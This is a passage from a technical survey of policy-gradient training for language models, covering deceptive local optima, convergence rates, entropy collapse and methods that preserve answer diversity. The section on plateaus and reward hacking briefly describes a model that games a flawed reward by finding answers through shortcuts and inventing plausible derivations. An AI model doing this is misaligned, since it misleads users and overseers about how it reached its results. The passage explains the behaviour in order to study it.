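$$\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star)}\frac{d\pi(y^\star)}{dt}=\pi(y^\star)A(y^\star)-\sum_y\pi(y)^2A(y)$$

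The sum is the average push on the logits, weighted by probability. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an answer whose logit rises more slowly than this average becomes less likely. The logit of a common answer with a good advantage can easily rise faster than that of a rare answer with a slightly better advantage.

Whether an answer is a deceptive local optimum depends on the model as well as the reward. A program that returns its input unchanged may trap a model that writes a working sort once in 10,000 attempts. If a model writes a working sort half the time, its average reward may already be higher than what the useless program earns, in which case training will make that program rarer.

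### Plateaus, local maxima, saddles and reward hacking

On a *flat plateau*, nearly all the likely answers get the same score, so the gradient is close to zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the only reward. If it makes each correct move less than a quarter of the time, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the series. Near a deceptive local optimum, the gradient is clear at first but leads to the wrong answer, and the reward flattens out only after the model has settled there. The two kinds of plateau can then look alike on a graph, but the model's answers are mostly failures on a flat plateau and mostly the same partial success at a deceptive optimum.

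A *true local maximum* is a setting of the parameters from which no small change raises the average reward. Despite their name, most deceptive local optima in the theory below are not true local maxima. If a model gives the mediocre answer 99 per cent of the time, moving a little probability to the best answer would still raise the average reward, and the exact gradient has a very small component in that direction.

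At a *saddle*, the gradient is zero but the reward rises in some directions and falls in others. A policy that always gave the mediocre answer would resemble one, because shifting towards the best answer would raise the reward and shifting towards a bad answer would lower it. Standard methods for escaping saddles rely on the curvature of the reward. Agarwal and colleagues show that in their chain the higher derivatives are also exponentially small, so these methods may not help there.

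*Reward hacking* happens when a flawed reward gives a bad behaviour the highest score. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes a "clever slacker", a model that exploits whatever the reward leaves out. If only the final answer counts, a model can find it by a shortcut and then invent a plausible derivation. Such a model already has the highest possible score, so better optimisation would not change its behaviour, whereas it would free a model from a deceptive local optimum.

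Four cases show how small details change the classification:

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program returns every list unchanged and passes the 30 per cent of tests in which the list was already sorted | Deceptive local optimum | A working program would pass every test, but the model rarely writes one |
| The same program, when every test list was already sorted | Reward hacking | The useless program gets full marks |
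| A model tries to guess a long password and always fails | Flat plateau | All its likely answers score 0 |
| A model declines to answer hard questions, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0 | Depends on what the model could learn | See below |

In the last case, suppose the model is right 30 per cent of the time when it answers. Answering then earns −0.4 on average, so training favours declining. If the model could have learned to be right 90 per cent of the time, which would earn 0.8 on average, declining was a deceptive local optimum. The reward curve would look the same if nobody could answer these questions and declining was the best policy.

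A flawed score can also create a deceptive local optimum without causing reward hacking. If a reward model gives a bad answer a middling score but still scores the best answer highest, training may settle on the bad answer before it finds the best one.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues proved that policy gradient training eventually reaches the best policy, whatever the starting parameters, under three main conditions:

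- The policy is *tabular*, which means that it has a separate logit for every action in every state.
- Each update uses the exact gradient, with a small enough step size.
- Training starts from every possible state with some positive probability.

Language models meet none of these conditions. A state would be a prompt plus the text written so far, and the model uses the same parameters in every state. Training estimates the gradient from samples, and it normally starts each rollout from the prompt rather than from an arbitrary half-finished answer. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a deceptive reward alone need not stop training permanently.

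It gives no indication of how long training takes. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall from the best reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer reaches at any time during training. If that probability falls to one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing until about $10^{12}$ updates have passed. When all $K$ answers start out equally likely, the best answer's probability only ever rises, so $c$ is $1/K$. A pretrained language model starts nowhere near such an even distribution.

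Mei and colleagues illustrate the effect of the starting point with three answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. In both of their runs, the worst answer started with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best answer started at 5 per cent and the second best at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best answer and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reports that earlier experiments found this "softmax gravity well" in single-state problems, a navigation task and image classification.

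Tasks with many steps can be much worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks in which exact-gradient training with step size $\eta$ needs at least

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\Omega\left(1/(1-\gamma)\right)}}$$

updates, even from a favourable starting policy. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the discounted reward reaches, and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. These are worst cases built for the proof. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the same cause as in the three-answer example: the probability of the best action gets close to zero.

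### How bad answers deepen the trap

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why a policy that has settled on a mediocre answer tends to stay there. As long as the policy sometimes gives worse answers, they pull the average reward below the mediocre answer's reward, so that answer keeps a positive advantage and training keeps reinforcing it. Because the answer is common, its logit grows at nearly full speed. The best answer has a larger advantage, but its logit barely grows because its probability is so small.

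Without the bad answers, the average reward would lie between the rewards of the mediocre and best answers. The mediocre answer would then have a negative advantage, and training would shift probability from it to the best answer from the start. The trap therefore depends on having a rare best answer, a common mediocre one, and enough bad ones to pull the average reward below that of the mediocre answer.

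### A worked example

Consider a model with 901 possible answers to a prompt, each with its own logit:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate at which its logit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | 1.818 | 0.0018 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.618 | 0.1618 |
| Each of 899 bad ones | −1 | 0.001 | −0.182 | −0.0002 |

The average reward is $0.001+0.08-0.899=-0.818$, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages. The best answer has the largest advantage, but the mediocre answer is 100 times as common, so its logit grows about 89 times faster.

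The best answer's logit rises by only 0.0018, while the weighted average of all the logit changes is about 0.0160. Its probability therefore falls at a relative rate of $0.0018-0.0160=-0.0142$, or about 1.4 per cent per unit of training time. (A unit of training time is one update with a step size of 1, or ten updates with a step size of 0.1.) The mediocre answer's probability grows by about 15 per cent per unit.

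Following the exact gradient gives approximately these results:

| Training time | Mediocre answer | Best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | −0.82 |
| 7 | 50% | 1 in 1,800 | −0.10 |
| 15 | 90% | 1 in 8,900 | 0.62 |
| 67 | 99% | 1 in 88,000 | 0.78 |
| 570 | 99.9% | 1 in 880,000 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises in every row while the best answer becomes rarer. If the mediocre answer had scored −1 like the bad ones, the best answer would have been the only one with a positive advantage, and it would have reached 50 per cent after about 500 units.

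How long would the model take to escape? For an optimistic estimate, suppose that all the bad answers vanish once the mediocre answer reaches 99 per cent. The probability $p$ of the best answer then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=0.4\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where 0.4 is twice the difference between the two rewards. From a small starting value, $p$ takes about $2.5/p$ units to reach one half. Starting at 1 in 88,000, this is about 220,000 units, more than 3,000 times as long as the mediocre answer took to reach 99 per cent.

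In fact the bad answers do not vanish. Let $b$ be their combined probability. When the mediocre answer dominates, the relative rate of change in the best answer's probability is approximately

$$0.4\,p-1.8\,b$$

so the best answer keeps losing ground until it is 4.5 times as likely as all the bad answers together. Mei and colleagues derived the same threshold for three answers. At the start of this example, the best answer is only 1/899 as likely as the bad ones combined. Each bad answer is also about as rare as the best one, so training barely moves its logit, and they all shrink almost in step. Reaching the threshold with exact gradients would take a number of time units that is hundreds of digits long. Agarwal's theorem still applies to this example, but no real training run could last long enough for it to matter.

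Much of that delay comes from having 899 separate bad answers. If one bad answer had their combined probability, training would quickly lower its logit, and the escape would take closer to a million units. A language model probably falls somewhere between these cases, because its bad answers often share features and an update against one can make many others less likely.

### What changes when training uses samples

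The exact gradient includes every answer, even those the model almost never gives, but real training uses only the answers sampled from the model. At the start of the worked example, 57 per cent of groups of eight rollouts would contain the mediocre answer and 0.8 per cent would contain the best one. By the time the mediocre answer reached 99 per cent, only about one group in 11,000 would contain the best answer, and most training runs would end before sampling such a group.

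In GRPO, a group of eight mediocre answers with equal rewards has advantages of zero, so it does not push the model further toward mediocre answers. If seven answers are mediocre and one is the best, dividing by the standard deviation gives the best answer an advantage of 2.65, even though the difference in reward is small. Its advantage would be the same if the other seven had failed completely. But the same division also gives seven mediocre answers an advantage of 0.38 each when the eighth is bad, and such groups are far more common than groups with one best answer.

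Some update rules can make a model settle permanently on a worse answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, both with positive rewards, and the mediocre answer's logit rises by 1 relative to the other each time the model gives it. If the best answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent, its odds shrink by a factor of about 2.7 after every mediocre sample. Its chances of being sampled at each later step fall so fast that they add up to a small total, so the model has an 84 per cent chance of never giving the best answer.

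Natural policy gradient, which removes the factor $\pi(y)$ from the change in each logit, can behave like this when it uses samples and no baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that with exact gradients it converges quickly however many actions there are. The ordinary policy gradient makes smaller changes as an answer approaches certainty, so in this two-answer case the model would eventually try the best answer again, though perhaps after a very long time.

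### The theorem on mediocre answers

Earlier theory had shown that once a policy has concentrated on a mediocre answer, it is slow to leave it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how far training itself causes that concentration. It compares two training runs from the same starting policy, one using the true reward and the other using an altered reward that gives the mediocre answer the same low score as the bad ones.

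Their main theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and steps so small that training is continuous. The policy is a linear softmax, and the answers' feature vectors are *orthonormal*, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Reinforcing one answer therefore has no direct effect on another's logit, as in the worked example. The mediocre answer has a positive reward, and the bad answers all have the same reward, which is zero or negative.

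Let $p_0$ be the starting probability of the best answer. The theorem states that if $p_0$ is small enough, the time needed to come within a fixed distance of the best reward is

$$t_{\text{true}}=\Omega\big(p_0^{-14/13}\big),\qquad t_{\text{altered}}=O\big(p_0^{-1}\big)$$

Training with the true reward takes time at least a constant times $p_0^{-14/13}$, while training with the altered reward takes at most a constant times $p_0^{-1}$. The difference grows without limit as $p_0$ approaches zero. A model can therefore learn faster from an incorrect reward than from the correct one, which is why Shang and colleagues call this error "beneficial".

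The proof follows the two runs:

1. Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows much faster than the best answer's, so the best answer becomes less likely. This continues at least until the probability of giving anything other than the mediocre answer has fallen to the order of $p_0^{14/13}$.
2. The gradient is very small when a policy is this concentrated on one answer. Leaving the area therefore takes a time of at least the order of $p_0^{-14/13}$.
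3. Under the altered reward, only the best answer ever has a positive advantage. Probability moves directly towards it, which takes a time of at most the order of $p_0^{-1}$.

The full statement of the theorem requires the bad answers to start with a total probability of at most a tenth of the mediocre reward, or 8 per cent when that reward is 0.8. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must also start with a probability below about one in a million. The mediocre answer therefore starts above 90 per cent, so the theorem describes how a policy that already favours the mediocre answer becomes much more concentrated on it. The worked example does not meet these conditions, because its bad answers start at 89.9 per cent.

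The guaranteed difference is also small unless $p_0$ is tiny, because the exponents 14/13 and 1 are close. With these rewards and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, $p_0$ must be below about $10^{-78}$ before the theorem's constants guarantee that the true reward is slower. Actual delays can be far larger than the guaranteed ones, as the worked example shows.

Shang and colleagues also ran simulations outside the formal conditions. They used five answers with the same three reward levels, and gave the mediocre answer a starting probability of 50 per cent and the best answer 5, 10 or 15 per cent. With the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. The stall lasted longer when the best answer started with a lower probability. With the altered reward, the policy moved directly to the best answer. They saw the same pattern when they replaced exact gradients with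 REINFORCE, sampling one answer per update.

The stall is related to the vanishing gradients described earlier, which Razin and colleagues studied and which occur when a model's likely answers all get similar rewards. In the worked example, though, a check of reward variance before training would have favoured the true reward, which leads to the trap, because the variance starts at 0.29 with the true reward and only 0.004 with the altered one. With the true reward, the variance falls to about 0.003 by the time the policy gives the mediocre answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

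Some evidence from language models weakly supports the theory. Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Shang and colleagues changed this measure so that a wrong ranking no longer counted as an error if the worse answer still scored below the policy's average, since training rarely makes such answers more common. They trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would lead to the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A later section covers their experiments with instructions that contain two requirements, which test the theory more directly.

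### When answers resemble each other

Reinforcing one answer in a language model also changes the probability of others. In a linear softmax model with features $\phi$, the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$ measures the similarity between two answers. Training on a mediocre answer with a positive advantage raises the best answer's logit if the two have features in common (a positive inner product) and lowers it if their features are opposed (a negative inner product).

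Reinforcing an incomplete proof that takes the right approach might help a model towards a complete one, since the complete proof needs some of the same steps. But a program that returns its input unchanged has little in common with a working sort, and reinforcing it could teach the model to do nothing and make it less likely to learn to sort.

Shang and colleagues proved a version of each case. If the best and mediocre answers have opposed features, the guaranteed delay grows faster as the best answer becomes rarer. From some starting points, the average reward never reaches the mediocre answer's reward, although some parameters would make the best answer almost certain. With shared parameters, training can therefore fail permanently instead of being delayed for a very long time.

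If the two answers are similar enough, and the best answer has the larger feature vector, the mediocre answer causes no such delay. When they are very similar, the altered reward becomes harmful because penalising the mediocre answer also lowers the probability of the best one, and training never gets close to the best reward. In simulations with five answers, the policy likewise stalled longest when the features were opposed, for less time when they were unrelated, and hardly at all when they were similar.

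These results limit how far the convergence theorems extend. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) called it an open question whether the ordinary policy gradient always reaches the best answer in a linear softmax model, even when a linear function of the features reproduces the rewards exactly. Shang and colleagues' example of permanent failure, adapted from work by Lin and colleagues, has three answers with independent features. A linear function can match any rewards for such answers, so an exact match does not guarantee that training reaches the best answer from every starting point.

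*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) studies a related method that learns from records of past decisions. It proves that with a linear softmax policy, the number of true local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with one prompt and deterministic rewards.

### Changing the update

Several researchers have tried to remove the trap by altering the training rule and leaving the reward alone. Mei and Osband analyse one called Delightful Policy Gradient, which multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by

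$$w(y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{A(y)\,\big(-\log\pi(y)\big)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a temperature. A rare answer gets a weight close to 1 if its advantage is positive and close to 0 if its advantage is negative, so the method mostly ignores the rare bad answers that keep a mediocre answer attractive. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the method ignores every answer with a negative advantage.

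The new rule escaped the mediocre answer much faster on the three-answer problem that took the ordinary policy gradient over 7,000 updates. Mei and Osband also proved that a tabular policy always converges to the best policy in the limit of zero temperature, and they bounded the time it spends near a mediocre answer.

The method is better at helping a policy escape a mediocre answer than at keeping it from being drawn there. In the worked example, even at zero temperature, the mediocre answer's logit would at first grow about 88 times faster than the best answer's, compared with 89 times without the method. Mei and Osband also constructed a case with shared parameters in which the method settles on a suboptimal policy. On a digit-recognition task with a small neural network, however, it recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

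*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses a deliberately biased update that stays large when the policy is nearly certain. If the baseline is set above the mediocre reward, each mediocre answer scores below the baseline, and the update pushes the policy away from it. With the ordinary estimator, raising the baseline would not change the update on average.

Another option is an entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that with a bonus of strength $\tau$, exact-gradient training of a tabular policy converges exponentially fast, but to a compromise in which each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$. In the worked example, a $\tau$ of 0.1 would give the best answer 88 per cent and the mediocre one 12 per cent. With a $\tau$ of 0.5, the best answer would get only about 5.5 per cent, and the 899 bad answers together would get about 91 per cent.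 A language model has far more than 899 bad answers, so even a fairly weak bonus could spread much of its probability among them.

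## How training narrows the range of answers a model tries

In a deceptive local optimum, a common answer displaces a better one. Training can also make one answer displace others that earn exactly the same reward. This does no harm at first, but harder problems or later training may require the lost alternatives.

### How one of two equal answers comes to dominate

When a problem has several correct solutions, each earns a reward of 1, so a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how training then favors the solutions the model already samples most often. These appear in more rollouts, so they receive more reinforcement and become more common still, while a solution that rarely appears in a group of rollouts gets almost no reinforcement and loses probability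 as the others gain.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. A and B are both correct and have a probability of 25 per cent each, and a wrong answer has the other 50 per cent. If four of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. The four successes split evenly between A and B only 37.5 per cent of the time. If three are A and one is B, an update with a step size of 1 raises A's logit by 3/8 and B's by 1/8. A now has a small lead, which grows even if all later updates follow the exact gradient:

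| Stage | A | B | Wrong answer | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| After one lucky group | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| When accuracy reaches 99% | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |
| When accuracy reaches 99.9% | 83% | 17% | 0.1% | 83% |

The lead grows because the average change in $\log(\pi_A/\pi_B)$ is proportional to $\pi_A-\pi_B$. If the two answers had started equally likely, exact gradients would have kept them that way, so random sampling in a single group decided which one came to dominate. In real training, every group adds new sampling noise, which can easily reverse a small lead but seldom a large one.

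Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. When all outputs started equally likely, GRPO settled on one of the correct ones arbitrarily. They compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so the first few draws have a lasting effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives a winner-take-all result for GRPO, and finds that a KL penalty leads to a stable mixture instead.

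The narrowing can continue after a model has stopped making mistakes on its training data. In the path-finding experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different correct paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling until only one per pair remained. Its accuracy on new pairs fell too. Their training used no baseline, so correct paths kept producing updates even when no attempt failed. In GRPO, a group with no failures produces no update, which limits this late narrowing. A KL penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy, because it also held back good paths that the base model rarely took.

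### Entropy collapse and its relation to reward

*Entropy collapse* is a steep fall in the policy's entropy, often early in training, to a level close to zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found it throughout their experiments, which covered 11 open models from four families and used no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$:

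$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Cui and colleagues modeled performance as $b - ae^H$, where $H$ is entropy and the constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. If entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, $e^H$ falls from 2 to 1 and performance rises by $a$. Entropy can then fall no further, so performance should level off at $b-a$. They concluded that performance gains use up entropy and that the ceiling is predictable.

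They also explained why entropy falls. For a softmax policy, a small change $\Delta z_y$ in each logit changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\Delta z_y\big)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces a rare one. In the reported runs, the tokens the model already favoured also tended to have high advantages, so the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage was positive most of the time.

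The curve describes ordinary training well, but later experiments show that performance can improve without the loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus, where accuracy had levelled off early.

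The relationship between entropy and performance also depends on the test. Jin and colleagues found that, during training on mathematics, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with single-attempt accuracy on programming problems, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.09 on MATH500. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that neither high nor low entropy is reliably associated with better results. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a seven-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 77.2 per cent for the best method.

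### Useful narrowing and lost alternatives

Training is meant to narrow the range somewhat, since a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers left. Entropy over all answers doesn't distinguish this narrowing from the loss of correct alternatives. In the three-answer example, the lucky group raised entropy from 1.04 to 1.09 because the common wrong answer became less likely, even though probability became less evenly spread among the correct answers.

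d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, therefore measure variety among correct answers only. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, their measure is

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

which is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. In the three-answer example it falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, including graph colouring and program writing, in which a program can identify the solution as well as check it.

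Three training methods, each tested on the same five kinds of task with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, reduced the variety of the model's answers in 14 of 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming prompts in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method.

Token-level entropy is a poor guide to how many strategies a model tries. A model can phrase the same algebra in many ways, so its entropy can be high at many tokens even when it uses only one strategy. Wu and colleagues found that a model can stay uncertain about individual tokens while its final answers become fewer. Lochab and colleagues measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. It averaged 0.182 after GRPO and 0.154 after GRPO with an entropy bonus, so the bonus made the mathematics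 slightly less varied. Entropy can also stay high when an agent's responses remain varied but stop depending on the input, a failure covered in the next section.

More attempts do not always recover the missing strategies. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems, with eight attempts at each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unfound. The study covered only the finished model, so it does not show how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning.

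Losing alternatives matters most when circumstances change. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option from a task, such as a colour or an ingredient, models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have a valid one left. Losing alternatives can also affect later training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that models trained with methods that maintain entropy performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks.

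### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Jin and colleagues report that a small value has little effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly, so they used a bonus that adjusts itself.

The bonus can also spread probability over wrong answers, as in the previous section's worked example. Lochab and colleagues tested a fixed bonus on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average pass@64 across five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 points compared with GRPO, but single-attempt accuracy on one model fell by 2.7 points.

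*What Broke & Why* reports that an entropy bonus applied to all tokens had no stable setting, and attributes this to entropy collapsing unevenly. Most of the entropy is lost on a few tokens where the model is already confident and keeps getting reinforced, but the bonus pushes entropy up on every token.

### Looser clipping and limits on confident tokens

Some training recipes raise the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. This remedy, known as *clip-higher*, leaves the lower limit unchanged.

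In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, this change prevented entropy collapse and made entropy rise. Loosening the lower limit had the opposite effect because it let the probabilities of unlikely tokens with negative advantages fall further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that both limits affect entropy even when the rewards are random. The clipping rule can therefore change entropy even if the model has learned nothing about the task.

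Cui and colleagues proposed acting on the cause they had identified. Their method Clip-Cov blocks updates to some of the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. Cui and colleagues compared both with clip-higher on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
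| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

With clip-higher, the larger model's accuracy rose from 21.8 to 35.6 per cent on AIME 2024 but fell from 84.2 to 77.2 per cent on MATH500.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the covariance methods. *What Broke & Why* found that Clip-Cov kept entropy within a steady range after both an entropy bonus and clip-higher had failed to. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8 per cent on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers ran to the token limit and almost never included a final result in the required format. Because nearly every attempt failed, there was little reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely affected the updates.

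### Protecting unlikely tokens

Penalising failures can narrow a model's answers as much as rewarding successes does. Huo and colleagues call this *squeezing*. Suppose three options have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and the model samples the rarest one and fails. An update that penalises only that option, with a step size of 1, lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the logits of the other two by their probabilities, 0.90 and 0.09. The most likely option's probability rises to about 96 per cent, while the middle option's falls to about 4 per cent even though the model never sampled it.

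Huo and colleagues counteract this narrowing by alternating ordinary training with phases in which the model imitates selected rollouts of its own, favouring those to which it had assigned low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method reached a pass@128 of 63.3 per cent on one olympiad benchmark, ten percentage points above GRPO.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that training gradually eliminates "reasoning sparks", unlikely but valuable tokens that open a new line of reasoning. Raising entropy in general would bring back irrelevant tokens too, so their method, Lp-Reg, protects individual tokens. Because the useful tokens tend to have higher probabilities than the irrelevant ones, Lp-Reg filters out the extremely unlikely tokens and keeps training from suppressing the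 other unlikely ones.

Training with Lp-Reg remained stable for more than 3,000 steps, in conditions where the comparison methods typically collapsed. Accuracy improved by 3 to 8 per cent in relative terms, so a score of 50 per cent would become roughly 52 to 54. Lp-Reg can only preserve tokens that still have appreciable probability, so it will filter out the right next step if the model assigns it a probability as low as that of noise.

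### Rewarding at least one success

A model that will have several attempts at a problem doesn't need every attempt to succeed. *Pass@k objectives* train for this directly by maximising the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Since pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With $k=8$, a problem with a success rate of 1 per cent gets about 7.5 times its ordinary weight, while one with a success rate of 50 per cent gets one-sixteenth as much as usual. Training therefore does little to improve the model on problems it already solves fairly often.

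The version that Qu and colleagues used also gives credit to failures. It considers every possible set of $k$ rollouts from a group, and rewards each rollout according to how many of the sets that include it contain a success. In a group of eight with $k=4$ and a single success, each failed rollout gets 43 per cent as much credit as the successful one. With four successes, each failure gets 97 per cent as much credit as a success, which leaves almost no pressure to concentrate on the answers that worked.

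Lochab and colleagues compared a pass@k objective with several other methods. Their own, UCPO, keeps the total credit for correct rollouts the same as in GRPO but gives more of it to the less likely ones. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt and with 64:

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B, 1 / 64 | DeepSeek-Distill 7B, 1 / 64 | Qwen2.5-7B, 1 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
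| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 31.4% / 69.0% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% / 74.0% | 48.8% / 81.7% | 31.6% / 70.3% |
| Pass@k objective | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

Training with the pass@k objective raised scores by up to three points with 64 attempts but lowered them by about five to seven points with one attempt. UCPO did better on both measures with all three models, which suggests that choosing among correct answers is a more efficient way to keep variety than giving credit to wrong ones.

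### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, combines pass@k objectives for many values of $k$. It starts from the objective of supervised learning, the logarithm of the success rate, and shows that

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the term for $k=1$. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps roughly as many terms as there are rollouts in a group. Implementing it requires only the change mentioned earlier, dividing by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. A single success among 16 rollouts then has an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 in GRPO.

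The effect is to redistribute effort among problems. Each method multiplies $\nabla p$ by a weight that depends on the success rate:

| Success rate | Ordinary policy gradient | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 16 terms | Exact logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems with success rates of 10 and 90 per cent, while MaxRL gives the harder problem about seven times the weight of the easier one. At very low success rates, however, MaxRL's weight is far below that of the exact logarithm. *SERA* (2026) addresses this by giving more rollouts to prompts that the model rarely solves.

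On an image classification task where the researchers could also train on the exact logarithm, MaxRL nearly matched the results of that training when given enough rollouts. The ordinary policy gradient made little progress from the same low starting accuracy. For a maze task, the researchers first trained a small model briefly with supervision so that it would sometimes succeed. MaxRL with 16 rollouts per prompt then did better than GRPO with 128.

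The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it improved pass@k relative to both the base model and the GRPO-trained one. In a test with a much smaller model on GSM8K, MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data.

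MaxRL's advantage in single-attempt accuracy is less certain. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), MaxRL again had a higher pass@32 than REINFORCE on mathematics, but REINFORCE was slightly more accurate with one attempt, at 24.8 per cent against 24.0 per cent.

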